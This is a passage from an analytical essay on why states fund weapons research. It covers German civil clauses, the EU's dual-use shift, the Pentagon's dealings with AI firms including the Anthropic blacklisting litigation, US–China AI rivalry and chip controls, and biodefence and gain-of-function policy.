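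Even so, universities that depend on Pentagon money can't easily ignore what the Pentagon asks for. Carnegie Mellon gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon. In a debate about the ethics of this money, members of its computer science school distinguished weapons research from other military research. They classed Crusher, a self-driving tactical vehicle, as non-weapons research because the university had not fitted any weapons to it.

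### Civil clauses

Some universities have tried to avoid this influence by refusing all military work. German universities do this through a "civil clause", a commitment to research only for civilian and peaceful purposes. The first dates from 1946, when the Technical University of Berlin opened under Allied occupation. Its predecessor had worked on the V-2 rocket, and the occupying powers banned the new university from military research. The university's senate renewed the commitment in 1991. More than 70 German universities and research institutions now have a clause, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025), written by members of a group of scientists who campaign to keep the clauses.

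The founding treaty of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, bars it from military work. Japan's national science council promised in 1950 never to do research for war. When the Japanese defence ministry began funding university research directly in 2015, the council repeated its position and asked the government to put more money into civilian research instead.

Civil clauses are weak when research is dual-use, because a university can turn down a grant from the defence ministry but can't stop an army from using what its scientists publish. Many clauses are voluntary declarations with no clear penalty for breaking them. A committee of Germany's national science academy and main research funder has also warned that some clauses, depending on their wording, may violate the German constitution's protection of research freedom. Altmann and colleagues reply that researchers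 aren't free either if a lack of civilian money forces them to take military contracts. Nobody seems to have measured whether universities with a clause do different research from those without one.

Governments have turned against the clauses since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Bavaria passed a law in 2024 that bans them and pushes its universities to cooperate with the army. The federal research ministry said in 2020 that it supported only civilian research, but in 2024 it proposed to pay for more cooperation between civilian and military scientists. The coalition that took office in 2025 has dropped the commitment to civilian research only. DESY, a large physics laboratory in Hamburg, began to discuss in June 2024 whether to allow military research, and some of its staff soon started a petition against allowing it.

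The European Union is making a similar change with much more money. Its main research programme, Horizon Europe, was limited to civilian applications when it began in 2021. In January 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, called for more research with both civilian and military aims. In its rearmament plan of March 2025, the Commission said the European Innovation Council, which backs start-ups, would invest in dual-use technology. That July it proposed a €175 billion successor to Horizon Europe for 2028 to 2034 that would be open to dual-use research. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

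These changes don't oblige any university to do military work. But the association of German university heads has warned that governments may fund dual-use research from civilian budgets. If they do, a university that keeps its civil clause will compete for a smaller pool of civilian grants.

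## Artificial intelligence and who steers when private firms pay

The Pentagon was the main funder of American AI research for about three decades. Companies now pay for most of it and build mainly for civilian customers. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) contrasts this with earlier military technologies, which governments funded for their own security needs. To get the best AI, the Pentagon has to persuade, pay or force companies to let it use what they have already built.

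Private funding of AI poses a problem for all three views of why states fund weapons research. Rivalry can explain a government's budget, but no government decided how much Amazon should spend on data centres. The domestic view fits firms that depend on military contracts, but the largest AI firms don't depend on them. The restraint view is about states that decline weapons, but a state that gave up military AI would still have companies on its territory making most of what a military programme needs. The best-known refusals so far have also come from companies, not states.

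### Company spending and military budgets

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together, that is as much as $740 billion, or three and a half times what the United States is spending on all military R&D in fiscal 2026.

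Military AI budgets are much smaller. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*.

The comparison is rough, for several reasons:

- Capital spending isn't research. It pays for buildings, chips and power equipment, and leaves out most researchers' salaries.
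- Some of it has nothing to do with AI. Amazon also builds warehouses.
- The Pentagon's figure for autonomous systems includes the bodies and engines of drones, but may miss AI software inside other programmes and classified work.
- The 2026 company figures are plans, and the Pentagon's are requests.

Even if only a quarter of the firms' planned spending were for AI, that amount would still be more than 13 times the Pentagon's request for autonomous systems.

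The most important difference is that the Pentagon can pay for access to a model that a company spent billions developing for other customers, so it doesn't need to match the companies' spending. A small military budget can therefore buy a lot of capability, but it gives the Pentagon little say over what the companies develop.

### Project Maven and the weapons pledges

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. When its employees found out, several thousand signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and some resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

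Google gave up little money, because the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first. The Pentagon continued the project with other firms, led by the data company Palantir, and the 2027 budget request still includes money for the Maven Smart System, according to MeriTalk.

The protest also proved unrepresentative of the industry. Bowne surveyed and interviewed people who ran AI firms, and found that they generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer. They wanted quick, flexible contracts, and Bowne thought the military's contracting rules were among the biggest obstacles. He was working at the Air Force's AI programme at MIT, so the people who agreed to talk to him may have been friendlier to the military than most.

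Later events mostly support his view, though. OpenAI dropped a blanket ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies that November. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and two of its executives explained the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead.

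In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to the AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. That is about a thousandth of what Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to invest in 2026, so the contract itself can't have been much of a reason for it to change its policy. The firms may have been thinking of larger government contracts later, or staying on good terms with a government that also controls chip exports and energy permits. Some of their leaders may simply have believed the argument about democracies.

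The domestic view fits specialised defence firms better. A company that makes autonomous attack drones has few civilian customers, so it needs military demand, as Lockheed's Georgia plant did.

### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic, a San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, did not fully join the retreat. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

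The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the most detailed account of what followed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, one of its own platforms, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with.

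In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he met Amodei. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that he had other suppliers and that none of them would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

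Amodei refused. On the 27th, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

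Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce them through the software and had no direct view of how the military used Claude. The argument was mainly about who decides how the model may be used, since the Pentagon would have had the same model with different permissions if Anthropic had given in.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defends the Pentagon's position. Thayer argues that a military can't plan properly if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This is a reasonable argument for switching suppliers, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do, but a weaker one for telling every other military contractor to avoid Anthropic too.

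### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, because the laws behind them send disputes to different places.

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that Hegseth had gone beyond his legal powers. Much of her reasoning was about whether officials believed their own explanation:

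- Before the ultimatum, the Pentagon had never identified Anthropic as a supply chain risk. It had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.
- The government first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then stopped making that claim. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect.
- Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security only days before he declared its maker a danger.
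- The day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, the official who had written the justification emailed Anthropic to say they were "very close" to a deal.

Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but could not use a label meant for saboteurs to make an example of a critic.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the designation was reasonable after Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, took seriously the possibility that an "overly constrained" model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. The same court had already declined to suspend the designation in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation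 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges then said that one company's financial losses counted for less than the risk of managing the military's AI purchases from the bench during a war. (The United States was fighting Iran.)

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic, even as a subcontractor, from purchases that the second law covers. It can't enforce the wider ban on contractors' dealings with the company, and other federal agencies can't carry out Trump's order.

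On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's October 2026 report for DefenseScoop. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

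Without waiting for a final answer, the Pentagon was preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). As with Google and Project Maven, the refusal changed who supplied the military more than what the military could do. Refusing was more expensive for Anthropic, which told Lin's court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Google had given up a $9 million contract and stayed on good terms with Washington.

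In 2018 Google's employees protested against their own company, but in March 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief in support of a competitor, Anthropic. This difference may favour restraint. The Pentagon has so far managed to replace one firm with another, but it may find this harder if skilled staff at several laboratories share the same objections.

### A $54.6 billion request

While this dispute went on, the Pentagon requested tens of billions of dollars for military AI. In 2025 it had set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to test and buy drones and the software that coordinates them. The administration requested up to $54.6 billion for the group for fiscal 2027, about 240 times the $225.9 million it received in 2026. MeriTalk lists another $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal", a multi-year plan for AI computing under the government's own control.

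The drone money is in the research budget, but much of it would not pay for new science. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, told reporters that the wider $70 billion plan for drones and defences against them was entirely for existing systems and technologies. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps plan the military's budget, said research money suited the group because drones now change within weeks and the military would therefore buy small batches of many designs.

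The money was also far from certain. Most of it was in the administration's $350 billion reconciliation request, and by August none of the committee bills had included any of that request. McDougal's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* puts the autonomous warfare group at the top of the list of losses. Breaking Defense's *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* reports that the House bill would give the group $1 billion.

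That is less than 2% of the $54.6 billion request, but more than four times what the group received the year before.

The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reports that the compromise bill House and Senate negotiators released in early December authorises $1.141 trillion for national defence but not the $350 billion. Congress must still appropriate the money, and over the summer both chambers were already drafting stopgap funding bills because they did not expect to finish the full-year appropriations bill before the November elections. The Senate Appropriations Committee points out that stopgaps do not renew reconciliation money, so a programme that depends on it is not guaranteed even last year's amount.

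The funding Congress has offered since April would make the Pentagon a growing but still modest buyer of AI, although headlines that month suggested it would become one of the world's largest. The laboratories' 2025 contracts could also bring in less than the advertised "up to $200 million", which limits what the Pentagon may spend with each firm but doesn't commit it to spending that much.

The request may still have had some effect. Investors and start-ups plan around what they expect the government to buy, and a request this large shows that senior officials want autonomous weapons. But they also know that Congress often rejects such requests, and most of this one was for one-off money, which the Senate committee considers a poor way to encourage private investment.

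### The argument from competition with China

The most common justification for military AI spending is that China will build it anyway. Lewis Strauss argued in much the same way about the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but there is a better version of the argument for AI, which goes roughly like this:

1. AI is general. A model that is better at writing software or analysing images for a bank is usually better at doing so for an army.
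2. Progress in commercial AI therefore increases military potential even if no general asks for it, and neither country will stop commercial AI.
3. The Chinese government has a policy of "civil-military fusion", which aims to give its armed forces access to technology from private firms and universities. American officials can't safely assume that a Chinese company's work will stay civilian.
4. AI increasingly helps to develop better AI, so a lead may grow quickly, and a country that falls behind may find it very hard to catch up.
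5. Nobody can yet check reliably what the other side is doing with its models, whatever the two governments say in their talks about limits.
6. The United States should therefore keep its lead and make sure that its military can use the results.

The first two steps are stronger here than they were in Strauss's case. He had to guess that a Soviet project existed, whereas Chinese companies publish their models and anyone can test them. Abstaining would also achieve less than it might have in 1949, because the underlying research would continue even if a government refused to fund military AI.

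The third and fourth steps need more evidence. China is certainly buying military AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military and its suppliers published in 2020, and estimated that the military spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly comparable to US military spending on AI at the time. The purchases included autonomous vehicles, software for analysing intelligence and tools for electronic warfare. The true figure was probably higher because the records exclude secret contracts.

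In a later study from the same research centre at Georgetown University, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined more than 2,800 award notices from 2023 and 2024 to see who won the contracts. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were still among the biggest winners, but many smaller private firms, a lot of them founded after 2010, also won contracts.

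This supports the claim that civil-military fusion is more than a slogan. It also suggests that China's military is in a fairly similar position to the Pentagon, since both have to buy AI from private firms they don't fully control. It doesn't show that the Chinese military directs the country's leading AI laboratories, or that everything those laboratories make is used in weapons. A Chinese official who studied Palantir's contracts and the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause could draw the same worrying conclusion about the United States.

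### How far behind China is

The argument is most urgent if China is about to overtake the United States, but it doesn't seem to be, at least in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's development, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity but lacks chips. Huawei makes far fewer than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

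The gap between two sites may not match the gap between their countries, because China could spread its chips over more places and its companies also rent computing power abroad. The gap also matters less for some weapons than for others. Huge data centres are useful for training and running the most capable models, but a drone can recognise a vehicle with a small chip on board. China could be well behind in the most capable models and level or ahead in such drones.

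Even so, the figure is a reason to be wary of claims that the United States is losing. American officials made the same claim about Soviet missiles in 1960, when the United States was ahead. As a supporter of the race could argue, the current lead probably exists because American firms invested so heavily and Washington restricted China's access to chips, and it would probably shrink if either stopped. That is a reason to maintain the lead, but it does not show that the country has already lost it.

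A large lead also may not persuade China to give up, since in Koubi's model the state that is behind tries hardest. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, said in December that Huawei's newest chips were already handling substantial traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

The argument from China is a good reason to care about who has the best chips and models, but it also supports less than its advocates often want. It doesn't show that Claude was reliable enough to choose targets by itself, because a rival's weapons have no effect on Claude's reliability. Nor does it obviously justify excluding one of the strongest American laboratories from military work. The Pentagon answered that a supplier with its own red lines is a weakness in wartime, and the appeals court accepted this. A country in a close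 race might still prefer a supplier with two restrictions to no access at all, and the Pentagon could turn this one down only because it had several other good suppliers.

Rivalry with China explains the companies' own spending even less well. Amazon and Microsoft are mainly competing with each other for customers, and would presumably build data centres even if China had no AI industry. The rivalry has much more effect on the policies around that spending, especially the rules on who may buy chips.

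### Which levers change what companies build

Johansen and Kruck, two political scientists in Munich, have a theory of why Washington keeps changing its approach to these companies. In Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, the basic problem is that a government wants private experts to be as capable as possible and also wants to control them, but more of one usually means less of the other. Which it prefers depends on how fast the technology is changing and how intense the rivalry with other states is:

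| | Moderate rivalry | Intense rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow technological change** | Develop the technology jointly with firms | Build up the government's own capacity |
| **Fast technological change** | Leave firms to voluntary guidelines | Impose binding rules and penalties |

They argue that US policy on autonomous weapons has gone through all four approaches, and that none lasts because each leaves officials dissatisfied. The events of 2025 and 2026 fit the bottom-right box quite well, with a compulsory contract clause and severe penalties for refusing it. But the Pentagon also signed collaborative contracts in July 2025, and less than a year later it asked for its own $46 billion computing programme. It seems to have tried three of the four approaches at almost the same time, which the theory allows for but doesn't really predict.

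Government purchasing changes products most where there is no civilian market. Armed unmanned boats have no civilian buyers, so the military can largely specify what they should do. The compromise authorisation bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on how autonomously unmanned vessels must be able to operate. If Congress ever provided anything like $54.6 billion for drones, it would probably create a large industry that would lobby for continued funding, much as Kurth described for aircraft.

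When governments buy general-purpose models, they mostly get variants of existing ones. Claude Gov, for example, is a version of Claude for national security customers. Ordinary Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov has a weaker safeguard that can't intervene but records risk scores that Anthropic can't see. The Pentagon's other suppliers have also begun to provide models they have tuned for military use. These changes matter for misuse, but companies make them at the end of development, after deciding what to train and how.

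Contract rules and coercion have mainly affected who supplies the military and on what terms. Hegseth's clause applies to every firm that sells AI to the Pentagon, so it may have weakened more restrictions than his dispute with Anthropic did, though it attracted far less attention. His threats did not persuade Anthropic to remove its two limits but may have deterred other firms from adopting similar ones, though there is no good way to count restrictions that companies never proposed. Coercion also creates a problem for the government. Lin noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, in sensitive areas while they defended the blacklisting in court. The government wanted to punish the company but still wanted its best product, which is the trade-off that Johansen and Kruck describe.

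Access to chips has a much larger effect on how capable a country's AI can be. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This closes a gap that had let Chinese laboratories use Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who said the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access completely. The sources may have had reasons to exaggerate, but no Pentagon contract has had an effect on that scale.

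However, export controls slow a Chinese company that makes medical AI models as much as one that supplies the army, and they may do little to block drones that need only a modest chip. They also give China a strong reason to develop its own chips and to see American policy as an attempt to hold it back in general.

In the United States, electricity is often the tighter limit. The International Energy Agency found that planned data centres in Texas and Northern Virginia would need far more power than the local grids can now support, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Officials who approve a power line there may do more for American AI than a $200 million contract. But they can't choose whether a hospital, an advertiser or the Air Force will use the computers it powers.

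## Whether weapons work can be told apart from defensive and civilian research

A data centre that trains a model for hospitals looks the same from outside as one that trains a model for an air force. It can be just as hard to tell whether a vaccine laboratory or a pesticide plant is doing weapons work. This uncertainty makes the security dilemma worse, though much less so for technologies such as battleships, which are easy to distinguish from civilian ships.

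### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so this alone can't explain why states have limited some weapons and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the difference to two properties of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilian versions develop along the same path, how armed forces deploy theirs, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version into a weapon.

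Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. Aircraft are highly integrated because they have hundreds of uses across both. Nuclear technology is enormously important but not very integrated, because it has only a few uses at a few isolated sites.

If a weapon looks the same as its civilian version, two states that want to limit it need to inspect each other's facilities closely to catch cheating. When the technology has few other uses, letting foreigners in carries little risk, because they will learn almost nothing about the rest of the army. When the technology is widely used, the same visit could expose unrelated weapons and trade secrets. States then need intrusive monitoring but can't safely allow it, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

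Their theory is about treaties, but the same uncertainty also gives states a reason to spend more on their own research.

### What the dataset shows

Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed over time, which gave them 29 episodes:

- Easy to distinguish and niche (2 episodes): long-range rockets after 1970 and the first satellites. The superpowers reached agreements on both.
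- Easy to distinguish and widely used (16): mostly conventional weapons such as warships, aircraft and artillery. States agreed limits in many cases, with restricted inspections or none.
- Hard to distinguish and niche (6): states reached agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, but not on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles.
- Hard to distinguish and widely used (5): cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, satellites after 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. The BWC is almost the only agreement here.

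The most convincing evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian versions became easier or harder to tell apart while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles.

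By the 1970s, anti-satellite weapons were hard to tell apart from civilian spacecraft, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. The talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan damaged relations, even though the two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979, so the invasion can't be the whole explanation.

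Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" is based on only five episodes. They left out components and production equipment, such as semiconductors, even though most of these would have fallen into the same group and made their theory look better. They thought including them would be misleading, since states had little reason to limit them in the first place.

### Where the four technologies fall

| Technology | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civilian integration |
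|---|---|---|---|
| Biological (since 1953) | Low | Low | High |
| Chemical | Low | Low | High |
| Hypersonic gliders | Low | Low | Low |
| AI | Low | High | High |

The ratings for biological, chemical and hypersonic technology come from Vaynman and Volpe and cover the years up to 2020. Vaynman and Volpe did not rate AI, but they forecast that its military and civilian uses would be hard to distinguish and that it would be highly integrated. They gave high-performance computers the same rating.

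**Biological.** Doctors, vaccine developers and weapons programmes can all use the same organism, and they use much the same equipment. A few large programmes had stockpiles and delivery systems that could identify them as weapons work, but most were small and were part of defensive research. Special units kept the weapons. Civilian use grew rapidly after 1973, when scientists found a practical way to engineer genes, and by 2000 regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs.

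**Chemical.** Sarin, a nerve agent, and ethylene glycol, a common industrial chemical, are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids. Commercial plants often make many products with the same equipment, so looking at a plant from outside reveals little about what it makes. Armies gave gas to specialist troops, while nearly every industry uses chemicals.

**Hypersonic.** Gliders and spaceplanes need similar heat protection, and university laboratories study the conditions that both must survive. In 2021 China described its launch of a hypersonic vehicle into orbit as a routine test of a reusable spacecraft, and outsiders had trouble checking this. Vaynman and Volpe expected gliders to become easier to recognise once armies deployed them, which has begun to happen. A missile on an army launcher is plainly a weapon, so "low" distinguishability now describes the research better than the finished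 product.

**AI.** Vaynman and Volpe expect any sign of military use to lie deep in the software, which states will not want to show each other. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over Claude is a good example because it was mainly about contractual permissions, which satellites cannot detect. The "high" rating for military integration is partly a prediction, since Congress has declined to fund much of the Pentagon's AI request. Some military AI is easy to recognise, such as the software in a captured attack drone.

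The table gives biological and chemical technology identical ratings, yet the CWC has inspectors and the BWC doesn't. Vaynman and Volpe's explanation is that the biotechnology industry's worries about inspections mattered more. By the 1990s, chemical firms were used to government inspectors and had relatively few secrets left to lose, while biotechnology firms had many and strongly opposed inspections.

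That is plausible, but the ratings alone would not have predicted it. It also fits the later attempts to add inspections to the BWC better than it fits the original treaty. States signed the BWC in 1972, a year before the advance that created the genetic engineering industry, so that industry can't have kept inspections out. Vaynman and Volpe also mention Soviet objections to inspections and an American belief that Moscow had little reason to cheat. Their theory explains well what makes an agreement difficult, but it is less useful for predicting whether states will sign one.

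### Three secret projects

On 4 September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three American biodefence projects:

- The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live agents.
- A Pentagon agency had put together a small production plant from commercial equipment, to learn whether anyone would notice. It made only harmless microbes.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had reported, to check whether the American vaccine still worked.

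Each project makes sense as defence, but if the CIA had found the same three in Russia, it would probably have reported an offensive programme. The bomblet was the hardest to justify. The BWC's exception for protective work does not cover weapons designed to deliver an agent, and American officials had disagreed about whether the work was legal. The United States had also left the projects out of the annual declarations that BWC members are supposed to exchange, so other governments learned about them from a newspaper.

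A few weeks later, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Civilian biodefence spending rose from well under $1 billion in fiscal 2001 to several billion dollars a year. Congress's auditors found that the number of registered laboratories at the second-highest level of containment grew from 415 in 2004 to almost 1,500 in 2010. They also found that no single agency was responsible for deciding how many of these laboratories the country needed.

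The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He killed himself in 2008, before any trial, and a National Academies panel later said that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, a biodefence researcher carried out the attack that led to the boom in biodefence research. That boom gave many more people access to dangerous organisms.

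### How rivals read biodefence

Russia has repeatedly accused the United States of using biodefence as a cover for weapons work. It made this accusation about an American-funded laboratory in Georgia in 2018, and about laboratories in Ukraine after invading the country in 2022. The Pentagon had funded work at these sites through a programme originally set up to secure the remains of the Soviet weapons complex. In November 2022 the UN Security Council rejected Russia's call for an investigation. Only China voted with Russia, and ten of the fifteen members abstained.

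Russia offered no good evidence for its accusations about Ukraine, and Moscow had been making false claims of this kind since 1949, so the accusations don't prove that Russian officials are actually afraid. But those officials could worry about American biodefence without believing the stories about Ukraine. An officer who remembers the bomblet and sees billions of dollars going into closed laboratories could reasonably wonder what else the Americans haven't declared.

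The United States and Russia suspect each other of weapons work. The State Department says that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, but it has published little of the evidence. In 2024 *The Washington Post* published satellite images of new laboratory buildings at Sergiev Posad, a military site from the Soviet programme. Russia says that its work is defensive, and the buildings would look much the same whether it was defensive or offensive.

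### The case for studying threats

Defenders of biodefence reply, with good reason, that nobody can test a vaccine or a detector without the thing it is supposed to stop. The work has also had civilian benefits. The United States spent heavily on a safer smallpox vaccine in case of an attack, and that vaccine turned out to protect against mpox, a related disease that spread around the world in 2022. A government that had refused to fund smallpox research for fear of alarming Russia would have had much less to offer against mpox.

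This argument is most persuasive for work on known diseases and on things a rival has already made. It is weaker for research that creates a new danger to find out whether a rival could do so. There is always another possibility to check, and each result adds to the knowledge a weapons programme could use. A rival that hears about the research may start checking the same possibilities. In a 2004 paper that Vaynman and Volpe cite, Leitenberg considered whether expanded research programmes might themselves encourage proliferation.

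Secrecy makes it even harder to tell weapons work from defensive and civilian research, but it is sometimes reasonable, because a government that publishes a list of the attacks it can't stop helps its enemies.

### The 2011 influenza dispute

Civilian funders have had a similar argument about "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Much of this research is harmless. The dispute is about work that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people.

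By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for both projects.

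The researchers said they had shown that a bird flu pandemic was possible and had given health officials warning signs to look for. Critics thought this benefit was small compared with the risk of an accident or of someone repeating the work to cause harm. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out the details. Flu researchers began a voluntary pause on such experiments in January 2012 that lasted about a year. In March 2012, the board changed its mind after reviewing revised papers, and the journals published both.

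The US government then introduced its first oversight policy in 2012. It stopped funding some experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses in 2014, and allowed them again in 2017 with an extra review. It issued a broader policy in 2024. None of these measures settled what counts as too dangerous, and people argued about it much more angrily after Covid-19, which some people blame on a laboratory accident.

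### The American rules in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told the White House science office to write a new policy within 120 days. The office missed the deadline. A former NIH contractor who had reviewed drafts told the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. Meanwhile, NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

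The policy that the United States Government (2026) adopted on 20 July replaces all the earlier ones. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could also do serious harm to society. The seven outcomes include making an agent spread more easily and reviving an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms, a technology that nobody has made work yet.

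Research that only *might* lead to such an outcome can still get money, but it has to go through several steps:

1. Before applying, the scientist decides in writing whether the project could fall under the policy.
2. If it could, the scientist and a committee at the university or institute weigh the risks and benefits.
3. A single independent board for the whole government reviews the project, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
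4. If the agency funds the work, the local committee checks it at least once a year.

A scientist whose project unexpectedly goes beyond what the policy allows must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy also bars federal money for life sciences research in "countries of concern".

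The policy's weak point is the line between "substantial risk", which means a ban, and "potential", which means a review. Scientists often run an experiment because they don't know what will happen, so they may not be able to say in advance which side of the line it falls on. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, told journalists in an article carried by 虎嗅网 that the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it is meant to scare researchers away from infectious disease altogether. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

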